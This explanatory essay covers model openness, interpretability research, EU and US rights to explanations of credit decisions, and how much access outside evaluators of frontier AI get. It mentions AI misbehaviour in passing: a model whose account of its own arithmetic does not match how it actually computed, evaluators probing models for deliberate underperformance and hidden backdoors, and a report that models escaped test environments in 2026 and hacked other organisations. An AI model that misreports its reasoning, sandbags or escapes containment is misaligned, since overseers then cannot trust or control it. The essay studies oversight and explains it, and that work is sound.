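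*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of components, grouped into three classes. Class III, the least open, requires the final weights, a description of the architecture and documentation such as evaluation results. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I adds the training data, the code used to prepare them, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints. Every component needs a suitable open licence.

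Olmo 3 has the components for Class I. Kimi K3.1 Pro may not reach even Class III, because of its licence. Willison (2026) quotes a clause in K3's licence that applies to businesses that sell models as a service and, together with their affiliates, take in more than $20 million in a year. They need a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. K3.1 Pro also has its own licence, and if Moonshot kept this clause in it, the model doesn't meet the framework's standard. Willison credits the company with consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

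### The dispute over training data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To allow this, the developer has to provide the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to provide the training data.

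Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected that people can't properly study or rebuild a model without its data. Defenders replied that some data can't legally be published. A hospital can't release its patients' records, for instance, and some countries let developers train on texts they have no right to redistribute. A stricter definition would have excluded models trained on such data, even if their developers were open about everything else.

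For someone who wants to audit a model, the critics have the better argument. A description of the data would not have been enough for the Georgia Tech study, which had to measure the influence of actual documents. But the OSI's rule requires far more than most developers provide. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires.

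A model's lack of openness also carries over to models built on it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a research agent whose developers released its weights, training data and code. It doesn't count as fully open under the project's definition, because its developers started from an open-weight model whose pretraining data are not fully available. A model built on Kimi K3.1 Pro won't count as fully open either, however carefully its developers document their own work.

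### Scores for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. Twenty of these concern training data, and others cover computing power, evaluations, usage policies and effects on society. Publishing a model's weights directly satisfies few of the indicators.

| Company | Weights of its flagship model | Score out of 100 |
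|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 |
| xAI | Closed | 14 |
| *Average of all 13 companies* | | *41* |

Group averages in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) imply that the five open-weight developers scored about 50 on average and the eight closed ones about 35. But three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. According to the report, openness correlates with transparency but "isn't sufficient for" it. A buyer can therefore infer little about how much else a company discloses from the fact that it publishes its weights.

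The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. Companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its energy use in 2024 but no longer does. The scores are a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models they are based on, such as DeepSeek-R1 and IBM's Granite 3.3. Moonshot and Ai2 were not scored.

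### Learning opacity

Ai2's staff may not understand how Olmo 3 learned, even though Ai2 has all of the model's data, code and checkpoints. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl distinguish *prediction opacity*, which is not knowing which real-world patterns a finished model relies on, from *learning opacity*, which is not understanding how and why the weights changed during training. They argue that learning opacity remains even with full access, because training a neural network is complex in the same sense as many natural processes.

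Most networks learn by some form of gradient descent, which repeats one small step a great many times:

*wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η × ∇L(wₜ)*

Here *wₜ* stands for the weights after *t* steps, *L* is the error on the current batch of examples, *∇L* is its gradient, and *η* sets the step size. Every part of this rule is simple and public.

Stein and Raidl find three sources of difficulty in it. One is sensitivity to the starting weights, which developers usually choose at random. For example, a hypothetical model could have a single weight *w* and the error *L(w) = (w² − 1)²*, which is zero when *w* is 1 or −1. With small steps, a training run that starts at 0.01 ends at 1, while one that starts at −0.01 ends at −1. Almost identical starting weights thus lead to equally accurate models with opposite weights.

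Another source of opacity is feedback during training. Each step depends on the current weights, which depend on all the earlier steps, so the same batch of text can have a different effect early in training than later. Replacing some of the examples can also change the course of training. Stein and Raidl think that removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, and that some opacity may therefore be irreducible.

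Their argument is most convincing for the exact values of the weights. Broader results of training can be quite predictable, even when training is sensitive to small changes. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points, although it doesn't explain how the models learned.

Openness also lets outsiders study learning opacity by experiment. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight processors. A university group could repeat the run with different starting weights or without some of the data to see which abilities change.

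### What researchers can read inside a language model

Researchers have made more progress on prediction opacity. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a method for tracing the intermediate steps a model takes to produce a single answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

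The researchers first train a substitute for part of the network that imitates that part's outputs using millions of features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer, then discard the weak connections to leave a graph that a person can read. Finally, they change some of the features in the real model to see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

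When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas becoming active before it answered "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had worked out the state as an intermediate step and had not simply memorized the answer.

Another example shows how a model's own explanation can mislead. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum and another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its answer was the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

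The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a graph shows only part of the model's computation, and it doesn't explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words affect the next one. Ameisen and colleagues found that a model running on their substitute picked the same next token as the original about half the time. They add corrections to make the two match on a given prompt, but those corrections have no readable meaning.

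The features are also somewhat arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the open-weight model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. In one comparison, only about 30% of the features were shared across runs. An auditor who finds no feature for deception might have found one with different starting values. Here, the same sensitivity that Stein and Raidl describe affects the tool meant to make the model readable.

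Researchers can use these methods to show convincingly how a model reached particular answers, but not to list everything it might do. This fits the AuditBench results, in which well-designed questions outperformed tools that read the model's internals.

### Language models built to be interpretable

For tables of medical data, additive models are readable and lose little accuracy. Language models have no close equivalent, although researchers have tried at least two approaches.

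One way to make a language model easier to interpret is to simplify its wiring. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a simple task, such as closing quoted text in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models with similar performance, and the researchers could explain some of them almost completely.

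But such models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable ordinary models. The researchers also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even the smallest Olmicro model has 275 million.

The other approach is to make the model's predictions pass through concepts that people can name. The company Guide Labs did this in Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model released in February 2026. Some of its concepts have labels people supplied in advance, others emerge in training, and a remainder has no label. A user can see which concepts contributed to a word and strengthen or weaken them. Guide Labs reported benchmark results similar to those of models trained on two to seven times as much text.

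This approach comes much closer to ordinary performance than the sparse models do, but it exposes far less of the calculation. A reader can see that a concept such as "legal advice" raised the probability of a word, but an ordinary neural network still determines when that concept applies. In Lipton's terms, only the last step is decomposable. A sparse model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, would be too expensive for anyone.

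### Who answers for a modified model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it without understanding how it works, because fine-tuning requires only examples of the desired behaviour. Someone could try to restore the hacking skills that Moonshot removed, and the company could not stop them. As Constantin points out, nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

It seems fair to hold the person who makes such a change responsible for it, and a business responsible for offering the changed model. Moonshot is still responsible for its decision to release the weights. The company tested the model's hacking ability and reduced it because it expected misuse, so, as Kroll would argue, it could hardly call such misuse unforeseeable.

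It can be hard to tell which company caused a model's behavior. Willison reports that the marketplace OpenRouter was soon offering Kimi K3 from seven providers. Their customers have only black-box access, even though the original weights are public, and may not know whether a provider has altered its copy. A harmful answer could come from Moonshot's training, the provider's changes or instructions that another business added to the prompt.

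Public weights make this easier to investigate. An investigator can run the same prompt many times on the original model, and if it gives similar answers, the problem probably didn't start with the provider. The investigator could then look for the cause in Olmo 3's training data, but only Moonshot could do that for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

None of this helps if the person who modified the model is anonymous. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large commercial hosts to identify themselves to the company, but the threshold depends on their revenue, not on how dangerous their changes are. A person who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result for free under a false name would fall well below it.

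## A credit refusal in Austria and the right to an explanation

A person who is refused credit usually knows which company refused her, unlike someone harmed by an anonymously modified language model, but she may not be able to find out why. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). Her attempt to learn the reasons led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what a company must tell people about how it scored them.

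### What CK asked for

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to give her this information. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to give her more than it had already sent because of a trade secret.

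D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The decision became final, but D&B sent nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought the company had done enough. CK then took the council to the Vienna Administrative Court.

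The judges there had reason to doubt what D&B had told her. According to the information she received, her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court thought that D&B should disclose at least:

- the personal data it used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
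- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted a list of scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could then have recalculated her score and checked that the company used the formula it had disclosed. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

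Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding introduction. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Selbst and Powles argued in 2017 that the GDPR's rights, taken together, required explanations in practice.

The CJEU held that the right exists, mainly because Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, and CK could hardly contest a decision she didn't understand. A company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and in plain language.

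Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement. She might not have been able to work out from an equation with 200 weights which fact led to her being refused the contract. A short points score might be acceptable, since the judges objected to formulas too complex to understand.

The judges also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. This could be a problem for a lender that uses a neural network, because a post-hoc explanation, such as one from LIME, might not describe the procedure "actually applied". The judges did not tell companies to use simpler models, but a company that can't explain its model accurately may have to switch to a simpler one.

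### Who gets to see what

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot settle the matter in advance like this. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The result is three different views of the same model:

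| | What they can see | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| **CK** | Her data, her credit profile and a plain explanation | Correct wrong data and contest the refusal |
| **Authority or court** | The material that D&B considers secret, possibly including the formula | Check the explanation and decide how much CK may see |
| **The public** | Nothing about the model beyond what appears in published rulings | Very little |

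This arrangement would have let the judge in *Loomis* see the COMPAS weights without making them public. The authority's staff must keep trade secrets confidential even after they leave, so a company can't easily argue that showing staff the formula would reveal it to competitors.

But CK may have to contest a score without seeing the evidence the court relies on. In lawsuits about stolen trade secrets, EU rules let judges restrict who sees a document, but they must let at least one person from each side see it, along with the lawyers. The CJEU did not guarantee CK a similar right. The authority or court may show her all of the evidence, part of it or, presumably, only the explanation. She also depends on officials having the time and skill to check a formula, and the Vienna court needed an expert to do this.

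The ruling gives journalists and researchers no access, because the right to an explanation belongs to the person whose data the company used. They can't use that right to find out whether D&B rejects reliable customers more often in some districts than in others. An authority could probably investigate this, since the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its work.

### The SCHUFA ruling

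CK's claim against D&B depended on an earlier case about who makes the decision when one company produces a score and another uses it. A credit agency could say it only supplied a number, and the lender could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated it, leaving the applicant with no explanation from either.

The CJEU closed most of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the case was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

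The case then went back to the German court in Wiesbaden. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the facts. The applicant had asked TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96% from a model built for that type of loan, and the bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk". Yet SCHUFA had no record of missed payments, and the applicant had made every mortgage payment.

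In November 2025 the Wiesbaden judges ruled that SCHUFA must rank the factors behind this score by influence, explain why they help to predict repayment, and say how changes in the data would alter the result. It may keep the formula and the statistical comparison groups secret. The judges did not accept its other claims to secrecy, partly because the company had already announced that it would publish its next score in full.

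Other German courts have disagreed about when an agency owes an explanation. In April 2025, a regional court ordered an agency to explain which data affected a score and with what weight (LG Bayreuth, *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025*, 2025). Nine months later, appeal judges took the view that merely producing a score or passing it on does not trigger Article 22 (OLG Bamberg, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts*, 2026).

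Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed the question on 21 October 2026. The test is whether the company's decision about a contract depended decisively on the score, as Nicolas reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026). The judges set aside four rulings, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that courts in Dresden must hear the cases again. For now, SCHUFA does not have to give these four people any more information.

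This test creates another access problem. To get an explanation from the agency, an applicant has to show how the lender used the score, but she normally can't see the lender's process either. mobiFlip's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) reports that the judges also strengthened consumers' position on proof, so they seem to have recognised the difficulty.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation, this time against the company that uses the system. Article 86 lets people ask that company to explain a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, according to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The decision must have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry association.

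CK could therefore make an Article 86 request to the phone operator, whereas her GDPR claim was against D&B. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, and only to AI systems. If D&B's method was a simple weighted sum, it may not count as an AI system.

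Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU published amendments that postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, and FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the new date for systems such as credit scoring as 2 December 2027. However, this date covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved.

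The right may have little practical effect before December 2027. Lawmakers postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 doesn't yet cover any system. They also postponed suppliers' duty to provide instructions, which the lender would need to explain a system it had bought.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor that turns down an applicant to state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies whether or not the creditor used a computer, and the applicant does not have to show that a score was decisive.

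The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied this duty to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said that a creditor still owes specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complicated to explain easily. JD Supra concluded that lenders should understand their models well enough to give accurate reasons, and that buying a model from another company doesn't excuse them. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist unless they were the real ones.

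The bureau has since withdrawn this guidance. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the 2022 circular to 12 May 2025, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists several items on AI and credit denials among the withdrawn documents. The statute and Regulation B did not change, so lenders must still give specific reasons. According to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), government enforcement and private lawsuits continue. A lender that gives false reasons because it doesn't understand its model could still lose in court, although the applicant can no longer cite the withdrawn guidance as current.

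### What would have changed the result

An American applicant might learn that she had "too many recent inquiries", but not how many were too many. The CJEU suggested a more informative kind of explanation, which is to tell the applicant how far different data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a *counterfactual explanation*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain decisions under the GDPR without opening the black box. It can be written as a search:

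*find x′ that minimizes d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ c*

Here *x* is the applicant's actual data, *x′* is the changed data, *f* is the scoring model and *c* is the score needed for approval. *d* measures how far *x′* is from *x*.

Under SCHUFA's new points score, an applicant gets 117 points if she has had no inquiries or transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past twelve months, and 0 points if she has had three or more, according to SCHUFA. The age of her oldest credit card is worth up to 81 points, with the maximum at 15 years, and the age of her oldest bank contract is worth up to 69, with the maximum at 20 years.

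Suppose a lender requires 650 points and refuses an applicant who has 580. She has had three recent inquiries, so she gets no points for that criterion. Her card earns 30 points and her bank contract 25. These figures are invented, but the maximums are real.

| Change to her data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | Refused |
| No inquiries or transactions in the past year | 697 | Accepted |
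| Oldest card at least 15 years old | 631 | Refused |
| Oldest bank contract at least 20 years old | 624 | Refused |
| Both the older card and the older contract | 675 | Accepted |

The lender could tell her, "If you had made no inquiries about accounts or cards in the past year, we would have accepted you." She could then wait before applying again. Next time, she could also compare banks within 28 days, since SCHUFA counts several inquiries in that period as one. If she doesn't remember making three inquiries, she knows which entry to check.

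It is equally true that she would have succeeded with a much older card and a much older bank contract, but she can't act on that for many years. The company chooses *d*, which determines the explanation the search finds. The search can also be difficult for a more complicated model, a problem that *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) examines.

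The best ground for a complaint may differ from the most useful advice. D&B's data about CK included her address and sex. If a different address would have got her the contract, she would have a good reason to object to the model, even though she could hardly be expected to move for a €10 phone plan. A company that mentions only things applicants can change would hide this from her.

Counterfactual explanations don't have to reveal the formula, which makes them attractive to companies with trade secrets. However, applicants who pooled enough exact answers could probably reconstruct a simple points score, as a paying customer can by querying it through an interface.

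### Does an explanation make the lender answerable?

The applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that her inquiries led to the refusal, but not why the model should count them against her. SCHUFA's customers have raised this kind of objection. One asked a consumer advice centre what his home had to do with his finances, and others complained of losing points for switching to cheaper providers.

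*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that the law should demand justification instead of explanation. It warns that explanations may fall to the lowest standard that legal and technical limits allow. The Wiesbaden judges partly required justification when they told SCHUFA to explain why its factors predict repayment. But SCHUFA can keep the supporting data secret, so the applicant can't tell whether its explanation is right.

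CK may need more than an explanation to contest a decision, as *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues. According to the paper, the GDPR arguably gives people a right to further evidence but specifies little about how contesting a decision should work. Her experience supports the paper's argument. D&B gave her intelligible information about her good credit standing, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that the operator used. The CJEU held that D&B must explain the difference between the two, but CK depends on an authority or court to find out whether that explanation is true.

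Even a true explanation can leave the applicant to do most of the work of correcting an error. vzbv, the German consumer federation, describes a man who wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate, and it didn't tell him where the wrong information had come from. In *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, the federation calls for the law to make credit agencies the main contact for problems with scores and to require them to have enough staff to answer.

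The Bayreuth judges held that people may claim damages if opaque automated processing leaves them feeling powerless. The risk of damages gives companies a stronger reason to explain their decisions than D&B had when it first lost to CK in 2019. D&B disclosed nothing more after that loss.

The law also gives people such as CK a right to have a human reconsider an automated decision. A human at D&B could correct her data or recalculate her score, but could not give her a phone contract. Someone at the operator could look at her bank statements and approve the contract, but might not know how D&B calculated the score.

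## The EU Code of Practice and proposed levels of access

CK had a right to an explanation because a decision had been made about her. Many of the dangers that worry regulators about the most capable AI models, such as help with cyberattacks, don't involve a decision about a particular person who could then ask for an explanation. The EU instead expects companies to test these models, have outsiders test them too, and report the results to the European Commission. How much anyone learns from this depends largely on what the evaluators and officials can see.

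### What companies owe outside evaluators

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and companies can voluntarily follow it to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, whose English text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have obligations for these models, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

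Before releasing a model, a company that follows the chapter must assess at least four risks: that the model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, enable large-scale cyberattacks, manipulate large numbers of people, or escape human control. Both the company's own staff and outside evaluators who do not depend on it for money or management must test for these risks.

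A company can skip the outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. It can also skip them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that its AI Office, which enforces these rules, held on who should count as qualified and independent.

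Under the Code, evaluators must get "adequate access to the model". This includes, "as appropriate", access to the model's activations and gradients, the raw scores behind each token, its chains of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, computing power and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation.

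They also need time. The Code describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and testing methods. But it gives this period only as an example, so a company that allowed less would not automatically break the Code.

After release, the company must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought. The Code doesn't mention activations or gradients in this requirement. The company may not retaliate against evaluators for their findings if they follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

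The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company may do this through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. An evaluator can argue about whether access to the gradients is suitable and necessary, but she can't tell from the definition whether she will get it. Best practice means the methods that the companies themselves accept as best, so if they all gave evaluators very little access, they could come to regard that as best practice.

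The Code is more specific about who is responsible for a model. A company can meet its duty to assign responsibility by putting senior executives in charge of the risks and having a board committee oversee them. Another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, must support and monitor the work. The Commission could therefore find out who approved a release. The public gets only a summary of the company's risk assessment, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

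### What the Commission can demand

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The Commission can also recall models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

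Another regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, covers the technical means by which companies must give the Commission access to a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation also covers how the Commission appoints independent experts, protects confidential information and runs proceedings that may end in a fine. An official acting under these rules has a great advantage over an outside evaluator, who gets whatever access the company considers appropriate.

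The Commission may have trouble using this advantage, because testing models takes skilled people. Its AI Office has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The experts who drafted the safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100 people. They pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, had recruited from the leading companies by paying much more than governments usually do.

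Martino Lena worries instead that access alone won't show officials the judgements behind a company's safety claims. Somebody has to decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and she argues that companies don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices. Her argument about disclosure is a good point about the law in general but somewhat too strong for companies that follow the Code, because they have to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request.

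### Three levels of access

The Code doesn't specify what access is appropriate for which test, so others have made proposals. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate three things that an outside evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it and time. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

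| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Queries, chains of thought, earlier checkpoints, versions without safeguards | Adds fine-tuning, log probabilities and control over how the model picks tokens | Adds activations, gradients and training towards a goal of the evaluator's choice |
| **Training data** | Which topics and sources the company left out, and which dangerous topics it kept | No more than AL1 | Detailed contents and how the company selected them |
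| **Company's own tests** | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| **Safeguards** | What they are, how the filters work and how well they perform | No more than AL1 | Exact thresholds and the data used for safety training |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation results. An evaluator at AL1 can find obvious weaknesses. At AL2 she can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its safety training hides, and at AL3 she can examine its internals for signs of deliberate underperformance.

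More access can also save time. Suppose an evaluator asks a multiple-choice question and wants to know the probability *p* that the model picks a certain dangerous option. If she sees only the model's choice, she has to repeat the question and count. For a standard error of one tenth of *p*, the number of repetitions is:

*n = (1 − p) / (0.1² × p)*

If *p* is 1%, she needs 9,900 answers. If the interface returns the log probability of each option, she can get *p* from a single answer. This method works less well for long answers, because many different texts can contain the same dangerous advice. Still, Charnock and colleagues are right that log probabilities could partly make up for a short testing period.

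But one kind of access can't always replace another. An evaluator with the full training data could still miss a backdoor that someone with the model's gradients might find. Thousands of pages of internal reports also don't help much in a one-week test, because evaluators won't have time to read them.

The levels are less distinct than their names suggest. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 "minimal information", but it includes the design of the safety filters. They also say that evaluators at AL1 have too little time to design their own tests, but elsewhere they describe 20 business days as long enough for this. In the table, AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum period, and only AL3 has a different one.

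AL1, like the best questioning methods in AuditBench, is "black-box" only in a loose sense, because it lets evaluators turn off a chatbot's safety filters or talk to a version that never learned to refuse, which ordinary customers can't do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the same three levels but moves raw chains of thought and system prompts up to AL2. Two evaluators could therefore both report AL1 access when only one had read the model's reasoning.

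### Do the levels match the Code?

Charnock and colleagues believe that their levels correspond to the three ways of being "appropriate" in the Code's glossary. They read AL1 as best practice and the minimum access a company should give its evaluators, AL2 as the state of the art, and AL3 as more innovative. They accept that others may disagree, and the Commission has not endorsed this reading as far as is publicly known. They also based the levels on what companies had disclosed about past evaluations, so unpublished arrangements could change this assessment.

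There is a fairly good case for AL1 as the minimum for low-risk models, but the Code supports a higher minimum for riskier ones. Under its opening principles, companies will often have to meet or exceed the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. If AL2 is the state of the art, it would usually be required for a model that might help someone build a weapon. Charnock and colleagues themselves say that neither best practice nor the state of the art is necessarily enough.

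Activations and gradients are harder to assign to an access level. Charnock and colleagues put them in AL3 because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. But the Code lists activations and gradients alongside chains of thought, which Charnock and colleagues put in AL1. The lack of precedent for this access is little evidence of whether a particular risk makes it necessary. If an evaluator suspects that a model deliberately does badly on tests, and could find out only by examining its activations, the glossary's "suitable and necessary" seems to cover them regardless of what other companies do.

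A company could reasonably use the three levels to describe the access it offers, but treating them as a guide to what the Commission will accept would be risky.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, has its own scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

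| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Much of what the company tells them | The best current practice |
| **AAL-2** | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company tells them | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| **AAL-3** | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Still less | Not yet feasible |
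| **AAL-4** | The same range, continuously | They can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that the version she received does so, assuming that the company will release that same version. At AAL-2, she might add that internal test reports and staff interviews support the claim. At AAL-3, she might say that she checked the company's testing and release process herself and relied on the company's word only for a few stated points. At AAL-4, she could say that the claim holds for the model in use today and that the company is not hiding an important failure.

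Audits cost more at higher levels, and Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce only part of that cost. An audit can also become outdated within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a company that rewrote its safety filter the week after an AAL-1 audit could no longer cite the result.

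An access level describes what an evaluator receives, while an assurance level describes what other people can conclude from her work. More access often comes with more assurance, but not always. For example, a company could give an evaluator all of a model's weights and then release a different model. She would have AL3 access to the first model, but her report would give customers little assurance about the product they use.

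Some questions also can't be answered by examining a model. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. An evaluator with full access to the weights would still have had to inspect the companies' test computers, or talk to the people who set them up, to learn whether the computers were cut off from the internet. Brundage and colleagues include both kinds of evidence because they want auditors to examine a company's hardware and management as well as its models.

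Auditors who depend on a company for future work may also go easy on it. The Code excludes evaluators who depend financially on the company they assess. Brundage and colleagues go further. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, follow standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Several of these researchers work for organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in seeing more audits. Developers are likely to point this out, though it isn't a reason to dismiss the proposal.

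### Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both scales

Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute both tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, but according to Charnock and colleagues they had less than a week. AL1 requires at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, so the evaluation falls short of AL1 regardless of what other access the evaluators received.

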